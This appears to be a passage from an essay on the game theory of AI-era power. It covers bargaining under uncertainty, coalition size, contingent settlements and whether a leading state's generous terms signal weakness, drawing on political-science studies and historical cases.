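In this model, a leader that knows less about its rival can offer less. Suppose the rival's expected share lies between 0.20 and 0.30, which has the same average as before, and conflict costs each side 0.05. The leader then offers 0.25, and the rival is certain to accept. With the earlier, wider range, the leader offers 0.10 and fights three times out of four. It would have to offer 0.40 to guarantee acceptance, and a risk-neutral leader prefers to risk conflict.

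Doubt about the rival's strength makes a leader more generous only if the leader is also risk-averse. Suppose again that the total is 10,000 units and that the winner of a conflict takes everything while the loser keeps 1 unit, and let a risk-averse leader have logarithmic utility. If the rival's chance of winning lies between 5% and 45%, and fighting would cost the rival 0.05 of the total, the leader should offer the full 0.40 of the total. This gives the leader a certain utility of 3.78, compared with an average of about 3.09 if it offers 0.10, even before counting its own cost of fighting.

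### Does haggling change the answer?

Real negotiations rarely consist of one offer. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) uses a richer model in which two sides could exchange offers for as long as they liked, and either could try to impose a settlement by force. The side content with what bargaining would bring made the best single offer it could, and the other side accepted it or fought, without making a counteroffer.

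Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, generalised this to a wide range of procedures. If a weak and a strong version of a rival would both settle peacefully, they must get the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse terms could imitate the other. Versions too strong for those terms fight. A single offer produces the same outcome. In the last row of the table, a rival that could expect only 0.05 from conflict before costs gets 0.25, although its costs are so high that it would have accepted an offer of zero. The leader cannot avoid conceding too much to weak rivals by talking to them for longer, because they have an incentive to bluff.

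Fey and Kenkel also found that real international crises with an ultimatum were no more likely to end in war than those without one. Their result does not cover surprise attacks or other moves that change what a war would be worth. Not every model produces the trade-off. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) changed when the sides in Powell's game could go to war, and found that the sides could then reach agreement after a delay instead of fighting.

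Powell's 1996 model also suggests that a leader should give most attention to a rival whose present holdings are far below what it could win by force, even if other rivals are stronger. In the model, war is least likely when the division of territory already matches the expected outcome of fighting. A weak rival accepts a given offer more readily, but a leader facing a weak rival demands more, so weakness alone does not make peace more likely.

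Some rivals may not be satisfied by any concession a state could accept. In models of this kind, a state that knew exactly what its adversary could win would always prefer conceding that much to fighting, however large the concession. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain made larger and larger concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and moved towards war as it became more certain. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A leader who faces such a rival will not find a better offer by learning more. The offer model applies only if the rival would be content with what it had accepted.

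### How large a coalition?

A leader with several rivals also has to decide how many of them to bring in. The size principle, which the political scientist William Riker proposed in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), holds that people form coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win.

Riker assumed a contest in which the winners can gain only what the losers lose. Suppose 100 people each put 1 unit into a pot, and any majority can take all of it. A coalition of 51 gains 49 units from the others, or 0.96 each. A coalition of 75 gains 25, or 0.33 each, and a coalition of all 100 gains nothing.

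Riker cited as evidence episodes such as the collapse of the Federalist Party after the War of 1812, which left nearly every American politician in the same party. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he drove some members out and picked fights with his opponents. Riker interpreted this as an attempt to return to a bare majority, but parties shrink for many reasons, and he selected the cases himself. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, credits Riker with powerful intuitions but finds mathematical weaknesses in his original analysis. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, connected the theory to a formal solution of the underlying game, then defended it against a critique by Robert Butterworth.

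If the size principle holds, a leader sure of winning alone has no reason to include anyone else. However, Riker added that people try to form larger coalitions when their information is worse. He imagined 101 voters, with two blocs of 48 and five people in neither. A bloc needs three of the five to win, but if it cannot tell what they will do, it should approach four or five. As an invented example, suppose each person approached has an independent 80% chance of joining. The bloc then has a 51% chance of winning if it approaches three people, 82% if it approaches four, and 94% if it approaches all five.

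A leader unsure of its own strength is in a similar position, since it does not know how much help it needs. This is a reason to have some spare allies, but not to give anything to the side they are meant to defeat. Riker's bloc approaches the five independents and never considers the other 48. The insurance argument goes further than his corollary because the leader also offers terms to the likely loser, in case that side wins. When a settlement prevents a war or allows more growth, the contest is no longer zero-sum, so a coalition of everyone may be worth something.

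### When a larger coalition is cheaper

Adding extra allies can even lower the total cost of a coalition. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rival buyers who bid for votes in turn, where the losing buyer always gets a last chance to break up the other's coalition.

A small example shows how buying more votes can cost less. Five legislators don't care how they vote and will take the better offer. The leader pays first, and its opponent will spend up to 100 units to defeat it. If the leader buys three votes, the opponent gets the two unpaid legislators for almost nothing and needs only one more, so the leader must pay each of its three allies 100, or 300 in total. If the leader buys four votes, the opponent has to win over two of them, so the leader can pay 50 each, or 200 in total. If it buys all five, the opponent has to win over three, so the leader can pay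 about 33 each, or about 167 in total.

Including everyone is cheapest here because nobody objects to the leader's proposal. If the fifth legislator wanted 80 units just to overcome a dislike of it, the leader would do better to include only four. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when bare majorities and coalitions that include everyone form, and showed that one of the original conditions for bare majorities was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired their result by also assuming that the winner does not pay every member of its coalition.

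A power that the leader excludes has the last move and can offer the leader's allies a better deal. If the leader has only just enough allies, losing one may be fatal, so it has to reward each of them as if everything depended on that ally. This argument holds even if the leader is certainly ahead at present, but only if someone outside the coalition has something to offer.

Parliaments provide some evidence. Tuttnauer, in *Supersize me*, notes that cabinets with more parties than they need for a majority have historically been almost as common as cabinets with just enough, and are normal in Finland, Switzerland and Israel. Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested five competing explanations with data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. They found the most support for the idea that oversized governments form when coalition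 bargains are harder to maintain, and mixed evidence that such governments form when the largest party is small and extreme. The data did not support the explanations that oversized governments form to change an extreme existing policy or to secure a majority in the upper house.

This is moderately good news for the insurance argument, because international settlements are among the hardest bargains to maintain. But a cabinet bargain has to last only until the next election. Less encouragingly, Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, found support in eleven democracies for the prediction that as the largest party becomes larger and more central, governments go from oversized coalitions to bare majorities and then to minority cabinets. The parties in the strongest position therefore share power least, which may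 be the right choice for them, since a central party can usually find the votes it needs from one party or another. A leader that mistakenly thinks it is in that position will also share little power.

### Known rivals, hidden rivals and everyone else

Each party has its own chance of turning out stronger than the leader, and under the insurance argument that chance limits how much it is worth paying for the party's goodwill. Suppose the leader's total doubt is 5%, and a party would reliably promise it a tenth of the 10,000 units if that party came out on top. With logarithmic utility and one unit left after an uninsured defeat, the most the leader should give for the promise is:

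| The party's chance of proving strongest | Largest share worth giving |
|---|---|
| 4% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% |
| None | Nothing |

A state or company with power that is visible to everyone falls near the top of the table. The leader should negotiate with it individually and may have to concede a lot.

It is harder to decide what to offer parties that might have hidden power, because the leader doesn't know which of them matter. There might be a hundred small states and laboratories, any of which could have made an undisclosed breakthrough. The leader can't offer each of them a tenth of the total, but could offer each of them one unit, which would use up 1% of the total. This would be worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.15% chance that one of them proves strongest and then keeps a promise to leave the leader a tenth.

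The parties most willing to sign would be the least useful signatories. A laboratory that knows it has no breakthrough can promise a tenth of the world in return for one unit, since it will never have to keep the promise. A laboratory that has secretly made the breakthrough would refuse, or sign and break its word. Insurers call this adverse selection. The small general offer therefore protects the leader only against parties that don't yet know their strength, which is another reason to make it early. Once some parties know, the offer model applies again, and the leader has to choose between offering everyone enough to satisfy a strong rival and risking a fight with one.

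A leader who includes everyone in a settlement doesn't have to guess who matters. But the leader must concede more as the number of claimants rises, and more still if each of them also gets a veto. Giving everyone a small fixed guarantee, and known rivals larger shares, would provide most of the insurance of equal shares while requiring the leader to concede much less.

### Parties with no prospect of power

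If a party is certain to stay powerless, the insurance argument gives no reason to include it. The last row of the table holds for any utility function, because a promise that the party will never be able to keep or break has no value to the leader. The offer model also implies that a party accepts an offer of zero if it expects to gain nothing from a conflict and would suffer in it. Hume's powerless creatures are in this position, and on most assumptions animals, young children and people not yet born are too.

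The insurance argument can even count against people who have no part in the talks. Each extra claimant adds to the concessions required, and two great powers might find it easiest to satisfy each other by sacrificing the interests of those who are absent. A settlement that looks inclusive to its members would then look to outsiders like one of Riker's winning coalitions.

Self-interest can still protect the powerless indirectly. It is hard to be certain that a group will stay powerless, since groups that seemed permanently weak have gained allies, votes or weapons within a lifetime. A rival with real power may also care about the powerless. If animal welfarists had the means to fight, a leader would have to offer them something for animals, and the animals would gain without being a party to the deal. Outsiders may also benefit from policies meant for others. According to the theory of politics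 in *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020), leaders who need only a few supporters reward them with private benefits, while leaders who need many rely more on effective public policy. Clean air and public order help outsiders too, so people left out of a settlement may still do better when more parties are in it.

A leader might also reason that defeat would make it powerless, so it should establish a general rule protecting whoever is weak. South Africa's courts have lasted partly because of this kind of generality. But a rule that protected only the parties to the settlement could protect the leader just as well, with fewer concessions. A general rule serves the leader better only if people outside the settlement would help to defend it, or if a victor would find it harder to abandon a universal principle than a private bargain. Both are possible, but in each case the leader's reason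 for protecting the powerless depends on how someone else would act. Anyone who thinks the powerless are owed a share regardless needs a moral argument.

### Terms that depend on later events

Two confident rivals may be unable to agree on a fixed division but still agree on one that depends on what happens. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied how this works when two parties with different goals and beliefs about the world build or hire an agent to act for both of them. The agent could be a robot, a company or an AI system.

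A theorem of Harsanyi's implies that if the parties share the same beliefs, a joint policy that is efficient by their own estimates gives each party's utility a fixed weight. Critch and Russell proved that when beliefs differ, the weights must change as events unfold. The agent carrying out the policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to the events so far, so the party that predicted better gets more of what it wants.

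In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake whose colour they have not seen. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Splitting the cake gives them 20 each. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This agreement is in effect a bet on the colour, although neither of them cares what colour the cake is. Maximising a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27.

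Suppose two powers are each 90% sure that they will turn out to be the stronger. They have logarithmic utility, equal starting weights and 10,000 units to divide. The same rule gives nine tenths to whichever side turns out to be stronger and one tenth to the other, which is the settlement in the worked example. Each side values this settlement as much as a guaranteed 7,225 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

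Contingent terms also make the deal easier to keep. A dominant party that had promised an equal split could gain 5,000 units by breaking its word, but one that had promised a tenth could gain only 1,000.

At least one of the two sides is mistaken, and the rule gives an overconfident side terms that look better to it beforehand than they are. If the true odds are even, the nine-to-one deal is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units. If both were 99.5% sure of winning, the rule would leave the loser 50 units, and at even odds the deal would be worth about 705 to each. With utilities like those in the cake example, the loser gets nothing and so has no insurance. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two governments that took each other's confidence seriously might instead both move towards even odds, and then the rule would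 produce an equal split. It would be sensible to fix a minimum share for each side first and let only the remainder vary.

The parties also need an event that both can observe and neither can fake. They could argue over a term like "whoever proves stronger." A published measure, such as each side's share of world computing capacity on a given date, would be clearer, but each side would then have a reason to build capacity just to improve its terms. That incentive is weaker under a six-to-four deal, where 2,000 units depend on the result, than under the nine-to-one deal, where 8,000 do. But a dominant party could gain 4,000 units by breaking the six-to-four deal, compared with 1,000 by breaking the nine-to-one deal.

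Critch and Russell hoped that joint systems of this kind would be attractive enough to keep nations from racing to build their own. They add that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A losing power would want the agent to be beyond the winner's control by then, but their model does not cover parties that keep some control over the agent once it exists.

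## Whether generous terms signal weakness and invite challenge

A leader that expects to lose a contest has much more reason to offer rivals generous terms to avoid it than a leader that expects to win. Rivals know this, so if they receive better terms than they could have demanded, they may conclude that the leader doubts its own strength, and then ask for more or attack. In that case, the terms the leader offered as insurance would bring about the loss they were meant to protect it against.

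The objection that generous terms signal weakness is at least as old as the Peloponnesian War. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, quotes the Athenian envoys who told the people of Melos that Athens's subjects would regard friendship with them as "a sign of weakness in us, whereas your hatred is evidence of our power". Athens later massacred the men of Melos. Treisman also quotes Machiavelli's warning that a ruler who yields to a threat usually ends up at war anyway, because the people he yields to respect him less and demand more. His own supporters also grow cooler towards him. So a leader who offers generous terms may lose allies and be feared less by enemies.

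In the worked example, suppose generosity adds a 5% chance that rivals attack a leader whose advantage is real, destroy that advantage, and leave the leader only 1 unit, since rivals that attack despite a settlement are unlikely to honour it afterwards. The premium then rises from 0.046 to 0.243, and the break-even doubt from 1.5% to about 7.5%. A leader with a doubt of 5%, which should otherwise include its rivals, should now exclude them. Inclusion would remain worthwhile for that leader only if the added danger were at most 2.8%.

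Firmness might also save a weak leader, which makes the objection stronger. In the worked example, a leader with an illusory advantage always ends up at its rivals' mercy, but rivals who never test the leader may never learn that it was weak. Suppose a weak leader that excludes everyone goes unchallenged half the time and keeps all 10,000 units, while a generous one always reveals its weakness. Exclusion with an illusory advantage is then worth 2 on average instead of 0. The protection falls from 3 to 1, and the break-even doubt rises to 4.4%, even if generosity never endangers a real advantage. If the bluff works three times in four, the protection is zero. How long a bluff can last depends on how easily rivals can discover the leader's real strength, and a leader in AI has to expect them to spy on it.

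### Why a small offer can be worse than none

What rivals learn from a generous offer depends on how often strong and weak leaders make one. Suppose a rival believes that there is a 90% chance the leader is strong, and that 30% of strong leaders and 80% of weak ones are generous. Out of 100 leaders, 27 strong ones and 8 weak ones would then make a generous offer, while 63 strong ones and 2 weak ones would stand firm. A generous offer would therefore lower the rival's belief that the leader is strong from 90% to 77%, and firmness would raise it to 97%.

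Suppose the rival gains 1 by challenging a weak leader and loses 0.05 by challenging a strong one:

| The leader's offer | Rival's belief that the leader is strong | Rival's average gain from a challenge | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | −0.02 | Stays quiet |
| 0.10 | 77% | 0.19 | Challenges |
| 0.25 | 77% | 0.19 | Accepts |

Here a small concession is the most dangerous choice, because it reveals the leader's doubt but offers the rival too little to be worth keeping. This is a problem for a leader that hopes to get most of its insurance from a guarantee of 1%.

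A large concession is safe only if the rival draws the same conclusion about the leader's strength from it as from a small one. If the rival believes that only 10% of strong leaders would offer as much as 0.25, while 80% of weak ones would, the offer lowers its estimate of the probability that the leader is strong to 53%. A challenge is then worth 0.44 to the rival on average, so it rejects the offer of 0.25 as well.

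The result also depends on the rival risking little. If it would lose 0.30 by challenging a strong leader, it would expect a slight loss from challenging a leader it thought 77% likely to be strong, so it would accept any offer. Challenging a leader with a decisive strategic advantage should bring heavy losses, so the objection applies best to rivals who can test the leader at little risk, for instance with a cyberattack they can deny, and withdraw if the leader hits back.

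The rates of 30% and 80% are assumptions, and they don't form an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by acting differently. In the table, a weak leader does better by standing firm than by offering 0.25. If more than about 32% of weak leaders stood firm for this reason, instead of 20%, the rival would gain by challenging firm leaders too. If all of them stood firm, only strong leaders would make generous offers, so generosity would indicate strength and the rival would accept even a tiny offer. To work out what its generosity will convey, a leader therefore needs to know how rivals expect strong and weak leaders to behave, not just that weak leaders need insurance more.

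### Generosity as a sign of strength

Rivals may read generosity as confidence if they have other evidence of the leader's power. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, study what they call countersignalling, in which people show their quality by declining to prove it. In one of their examples, minor officials make petty displays of authority while the truly powerful are magnanimous.

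The paper's example is a job interview. Applicants of medium and high ability got good grades, and applicants of low ability didn't. An applicant can mention good grades, and the interviewer will also hear from the applicant's former boss. The boss always praises high-ability applicants, never praises low-ability ones, and praises medium ones half the time. A worker of low ability is worth 400 to an employer, one of medium ability 700 and one of high ability 900, and employers pay what they think each worker is worth.

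Suppose the interviewer expects only medium applicants to mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet gets 900 after a good reference and 400 after a bad one, an average of 650, so mentioning grades is better. A high-ability applicant can count on a good reference, and so gets 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by mentioning grades. The argument still works if a quarter of the references for high-ability and low-ability applicants are wrong.

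A leader of middling strength has to look tough so that nobody mistakes it for a weak one. A leader whose strength is plain from other evidence can countersignal by offering generous terms, even though a weak leader might also offer them. In AI, though, outsiders have poor evidence of who is strong. Countersignalling also depends on the leader guessing correctly what that evidence will show. An overconfident leader expects it to show strength, but it may show weakness, in which case rivals will correctly take the leader's generosity as a sign of weakness.

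Feltovich and colleagues tested the theory on groups of 16 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each player drew a low, medium or high skill level, chose whether to get a good grade, and then received a test score. The score was related to skill in four sessions and unrelated to it in four others. High-skill players earned a small bonus for getting a good grade, so they had no reason to refuse one except to set themselves apart. In the first round, nearly all of them chose the good grade in both versions. In the last three rounds, they chose it 95% of the time when the score was unrelated to skill and 56% of the time when it was related.

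The results support the theory only in part. The theory predicted that no high-skill players would choose the good grade in the second version, but just over half still did. Medium-skill players also chose it less often in that version (75% of the time, compared with 95%), which the theory didn't predict. The experiment does show that people can learn to countersignal. But a computer played the employers, so it didn't test whether people recognise countersignalling in others, which a generous leader needs its rivals to do.

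A leader depends less on its rivals interpreting its generosity correctly if it chooses a form that would hurt a weak leader. For example, it could invite inspectors to examine its defences and the tests of its systems. Their report would expose a weak leader but do little harm to a strong one. If 30% of strong leaders but only 2% of weak ones would accept inspection, seeing the leader accept would raise a rival's confidence in its strength from 90% to 99%. Challenging the leader would then no longer be worthwhile, even if the leader offered nothing else. However, the inspectors might steal what they see, so inspection can endanger a real lead.

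Another remedy is to make the offer compulsory. If a treaty or a settled national doctrine requires every leader, weak or strong, to offer 0.10, the rival learns nothing from the offer and its belief stays at 90%. A challenge is then worth 0.055 on average, so the rival accepts 0.10, though it would have refused the same offer from a leader who made it freely.

Terms agreed before either side is ahead don't signal weakness, because both sides have similar reasons to want them. But who asks first may reveal something, since a government that suddenly becomes eager to sign may have had bad news from its laboratories. If a third country drafts the terms and proposes them to both sides at once, neither has to appear eager.

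### Concessions to separatists

Governments that face several separatist movements offer evidence on whether generous terms invite challenge, because each movement can see how the government treats the others. The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that such governments often fight the first movement to deter the rest. Her book on the subject draws on laboratory experiments with undergraduates, data on self-determination movements, and the recent history of Indonesia and the Philippines. In her statistical work, governments were less likely to concede territory when they expected more demands later, and ethnic groups were more likely to fight for self-determination after seeing another group win concessions.

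Other researchers did not find this effect. Erika Forsberg (2013) found that, after the Cold War, groups were no more inclined to violence when others nearby had succeeded in their separatist demands. To explain the disagreement, Bormann and Savun reasoned in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* that a government encourages other groups to rebel only when it makes concessions to rebels, and only if those other groups have grievances.

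To test this, they used the Ethnic Power Relations data on 723 groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. They recorded when each group saw another gain regional autonomy or a share of central government, and whether that concession followed an armed conflict. They assumed that the effect of seeing a concession halves every three years, and measured whether the observing group fought a new civil war over territory.

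Concessions that governments made after fighting were followed by more wars. For groups with neither autonomy nor a place in government, the chance of starting a war in the following year rose by more than 2.5 percentage points when another group had won autonomy. For groups outside government, it rose by almost 2 points when another group had won a share of government. The effect of autonomy concessions had nearly disappeared after ten years. Groups that already had a share of power did not respond, and Bormann and Savun found no sign that peacetime concessions, which were more common, encouraged rebellion.

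Bormann and Savun illustrate the difference with India. In the 1950s, Jawaharlal Nehru's government conceded only to moderates who rejected violence. Demands for states based on language multiplied, but no organised armed conflict followed. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread in the northeast. In 1989, a leader of one such movement, among the Bodo people, said the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

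Generous terms may be riskiest just after a victory. When governments granted autonomy to a rebel group they had defeated, other groups became considerably more likely to rebel. Governments do this to calm the defeated group, but they also show other groups that even a failed rebellion can win concessions.

None of this establishes that the concessions caused the later wars. Governments choose when to concede, and a state weak enough to need a deal with one group may invite challenges from others whatever it offers. The evidence that wartime and peacetime concessions differ is also weaker than the separate results suggest. The difference passed only a lenient statistical test for power-sharing, and only a one-sided version of such a test for autonomy. Autonomy appears to have encouraged other groups to challenge the state mainly during the Cold War, and power-sharing only after it.

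The study is still fairly reassuring about the objection, though. It supports offering terms before a conflict and giving something to everyone with a grievance, since the groups that later rebelled were those the government had left out. It counts against making concessions only to the one rival that has attacked, where the danger is large enough to matter. With four excluded groups, roughly the average in the data, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in each group's chance of rebelling would mean an extra 0.1 wars in the first year. If one war in five overthrew the government, the added danger would be 2 percentage points, not far below the 2.8% that a leader with a doubt of 5% can accept.

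Conflict after a concession may also result from the tensions that prompted the concession. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* uses a statistical model in which governments decide whether to share power partly according to the risk of conflict. It finds that governments do respond to this risk, and that power-sharing reduces civil conflict once the model accounts for that response. If so, simple comparisons make generous terms look more provocative than they are. But this result concerns sharing power in central government, and conceding territory may have different effects.

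### The emancipation of Russia's serfs

In 1861, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs who belonged to Russia's landowners. Five years earlier, he had told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. His private comments on official reports show that he feared a peasant revolution, so he made this concession to prevent a revolt while he still had an army.

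Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, measured peasant unrest before and after the emancipation of Russia's serfs. They analysed 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, which they coded from chronicles that Soviet historians had compiled from police, court and ministry archives. Slightly less than half of Russia's peasants lived on land owned by the state or the royal family, and the reform didn't directly affect them. Finkel and colleagues could therefore compare the change in unrest among the landowners' serfs with the change among these other peasants, who had lived through the same harvests and aftermath of the Crimean War.

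In 1861 and 1862, refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of liberation rose by 720% among the former serfs, compared with the decade before. That was about eight more refusals a year in each province. Thefts and violence roughly quadrupled. The other peasants showed no significant increase in either. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order, and from 1863 refusals among the former serfs fell to about a fifth below their earlier level.

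Soviet historians had political reasons to look for a revolutionary mood around 1861, and officials reported on the countryside more often in those years. Finkel and colleagues tested whether these biases explained the increase in unrest, first by using only events from an archive consisting mainly of the political police's records, and then by comparing 1861 and 1862 with only the three years before. The increase remained large in both tests.

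But the serfs seem to have rebelled out of anger at the terms of their liberation, not because the tsar looked weak. Of the 387 disturbances with a recorded cause connected to liberation, 350 arose from that anger. Peasants had to buy land they already regarded as theirs. The landowners drew up the charters that fixed how much land each village would get, and many used them to keep the best fields for themselves. At the start of 1863, 73,195 charters were in force, and the peasants bound by them had not signed about half. Some peasants decided that such a poor deal could not be the tsar's real decree, and waited for a second liberation.

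Finkel and Gehlbach, in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, turn this into a general model of Alexis de Tocqueville's idea that reform could provoke revolt. In their model, a ruler announces a reform that local officials with an interest in the old order must carry out. People treat the announcement as a promise and feel cheated when they receive less. A more ambitious reform leads these officials to deliver more, but it also makes rebellion more likely, because people react to the gap between promise and delivery as well as to what they get. Their *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* adds that unrest grew in the French countryside after revolutionaries abolished feudalism, and among the people who stood to benefit when the Ottoman Empire stopped letting private contractors collect its taxes.

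A leader could make the same mistake in AI. Suppose a government promises other countries a tenth of its computing capacity but lets its own companies decide which machines to hand over and when. The companies would have an incentive to supply old equipment late, and the other countries might end up angrier than if the government had promised a twentieth and delivered it on time. Looking tougher would not prevent this kind of provocation, but a leader can avoid it by promising less and not leaving delivery to those who would lose by it.

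The rebels of 1861 were unlikely to overthrow the tsar, and the unrest faded within a few years. Resentful rivals with advanced weapons could do much more harm in two years. But they would also negotiate their own terms, which the serfs could not do.

### Reputation between states

States have long fought over minor interests because they believed that yielding on one would invite attacks elsewhere. Economists developed the formal version of this belief. A chain with stores in many towns may start a ruinous price war against its first competitor so that others think it enjoys fighting and stay away. If the chain gives in once, every potential competitor learns that it can be beaten.

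Treisman objects that fighting uses up strength. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose an empire demands 3 units from each of two provinces, and each province thinks there is a 90% chance that the empire is strong. Each side loses 1 unit in a fight. A strong empire collects its 3 units by fighting and a weak one collects nothing, but after one fight a strong empire can extract only half as much from the next fight.

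If the first province refuses to pay and the empire fights it, the second province faces a tired empire. The second province would lose 3 by paying. By resisting, it would lose 2.5 if the empire is strong and nothing if it is weak, since a weak empire has no reason to fight the last province. The average loss from resisting is 2.25, so the province resists. If the empire instead lets the first province off, it keeps its full strength. The second province would then lose 4 by resisting a strong empire, or 3.6 on average, so it pays. A strong empire ends up with 3 units if it concedes to the first province and 2.5 if it fights both.

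Strong empires also concede in this example, so a weak one can concede without revealing its weakness. The concession saves the empire's strength and so deters the second province, which a fight would have encouraged. Machiavelli recognised this exception, limiting his warning to rulers with a single enemy and advising those with several to give up some possessions to one of them.

Treisman argues that Britain slowed the break-up of its empire by conceding selectively, whereas Philip IV's Spain sped up its own decline by fighting everywhere for its reputation. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, since the two empires differed in many other ways. Treisman also agrees that conceding is never rational if a challenger could then destroy the leader in one step, and this limit on the model matters for AI. A leader could sensibly concede territory or income to save its strength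 for other rivals, but not the one asset on which everything else depends.

Britain's concessions to Hitler in the 1930s are the usual evidence against generosity. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* argues that the standard account, in which British leaders naively hoped to satisfy him, is wrong, and that states can also use appeasement to avoid war in the short term. Even if the standard account were right, Munich would be a poor test of inclusion as insurance, because Britain gave Germany part of another country in response to a threat and got no share of anything in return.

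In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders assessed threats in the crises before the Second World War and in the later confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they looked mainly at whether the other side had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to do so, rather than at its past behaviour. Between 1958 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously.

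Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), used statistics on disputes between states to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a state's reputation should affect whether anyone challenges it at all, and the challenger has already taken that reputation into account by the time a crisis begins.

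Both findings could be right, because they concern different decisions. The leaders Press studied were reading private reports in the middle of a crisis, when they had plenty of fresh evidence about power and interests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo study the earlier decision to start a dispute, when a state's record may be the best evidence available. Their result is more troubling for a generous leader, who wants to avoid the first challenge. But states that back down may also be weak in ways the statistics don't capture, and that weakness alone could attract challengers.

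Backing down under threat also differs from offering terms when nobody has demanded them. Neither side of this debate has tested the effect of an unforced offer from the state believed to be strongest. The closest evidence is Bormann and Savun's result on peacetime concessions, but it concerns governments and minorities within the same country.

### Leading first and sharing afterwards

A leader worried about looking weak might delay offering generous terms until it has won. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a policy of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries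 that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

Others in the United States wanted to lead but said less about sharing. Katzke and Futerman report that in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They distinguish this from the dominant American view at the time, which favoured a general technological advantage over China and did not require a race to superintelligence.

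The attraction of sharing afterwards is that nobody can mistake the victor's generosity for fear. The leader would also know how strong it was before it gave anything up, and it could set terms that ruled out cruelty and extortion. As insurance, however, the policy fails. In the worked example, with reliable rivals and no signalling effect, the choices compare as follows:

| | The advantage is real | The advantage is illusory | Average at a doubt of 5% |
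|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude others | 4 | 0 | 3.80 |
| Win first, then share a tenth | 3.954 | 0 | 3.76 |
| Include others now | 3.954 | 3 | 3.91 |

A leader that shares only after winning gives up part of its gains when it wins, but sharing does nothing to protect it if it turns out to be weak and loses. For a purely selfish leader, this is worse than excluding everyone, unless the promise to share later reduces rivals' resistance enough to lower the leader's chance of defeat by at least 1.1 percentage points.

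If generous terms signal weakness, sharing after winning can still be better than including others now. A leader with 5% doubt about its advantage should prefer to wait if early generosity would raise the chance of losing a real advantage by more than about 4 percentage points. If rivals would keep their side of the bargain only one time in ten, early inclusion protects the leader so little that the threshold falls to about 0.4 points. The case for waiting therefore depends on how unreliable the rivals are and how much they would read into an early offer. The leader's confidence that it will win is a much weaker reason to wait, because early inclusion is meant to insure against that confidence being mistaken.

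The promise of a later share may not make rivals resist less. Katzke and Futerman think the language of the 2024 proposal gave China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. They point to Amodei's aims of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An offer of friendship after a permanent repeat of that defeat would do little to reassure Moscow. Allies would also receive their benefits long before adversaries did, and until then the adversaries would be in the position of the excluded groups that Bormann and Savun found most likely to fight.

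Amodei could answer that adversaries have more to gain from his bargain than from a hopeless struggle, which is true if the coalition's lead is already beyond reach. This is less convincing while the race is close, because followers in RAND's simulations had most to gain by acting then. A coalition that announces it will share only after it has won everything could also help set off the all-out race that Frelinger and Mueller fear. Under Patell and Guest's policy, the United States would instead decide on restraint before it had won.

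Whether a promise to share later is kept also depends on who controls the winning system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other states would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that racing requires speed and secrecy, which keep the public out of decisions. The voters and legislators who approved a policy of sharing might then be unable to enforce it. An early settlement doesn't remove this danger, which arises whenever a small group controls such a system. But it could at least give the coalition's rivals assets or inspectors beforehand, whereas a promise to share later would leave them with no way to enforce it.

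A leader can keep developing AI as fast as it thinks wise while agreeing now that whoever comes out ahead will leave the other a tenth. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* suggests a more forceful approach, in which one side offers arrangements that would make both secure and keeps up the pressure until the other agrees. He prefers warnings, which describe dangers that will follow anyway, to threats of punishment, because warnings are easier to believe and less provocative. If the other side understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses it, the refusal reveals something about its intentions, and the first side can strengthen its own forces in response.

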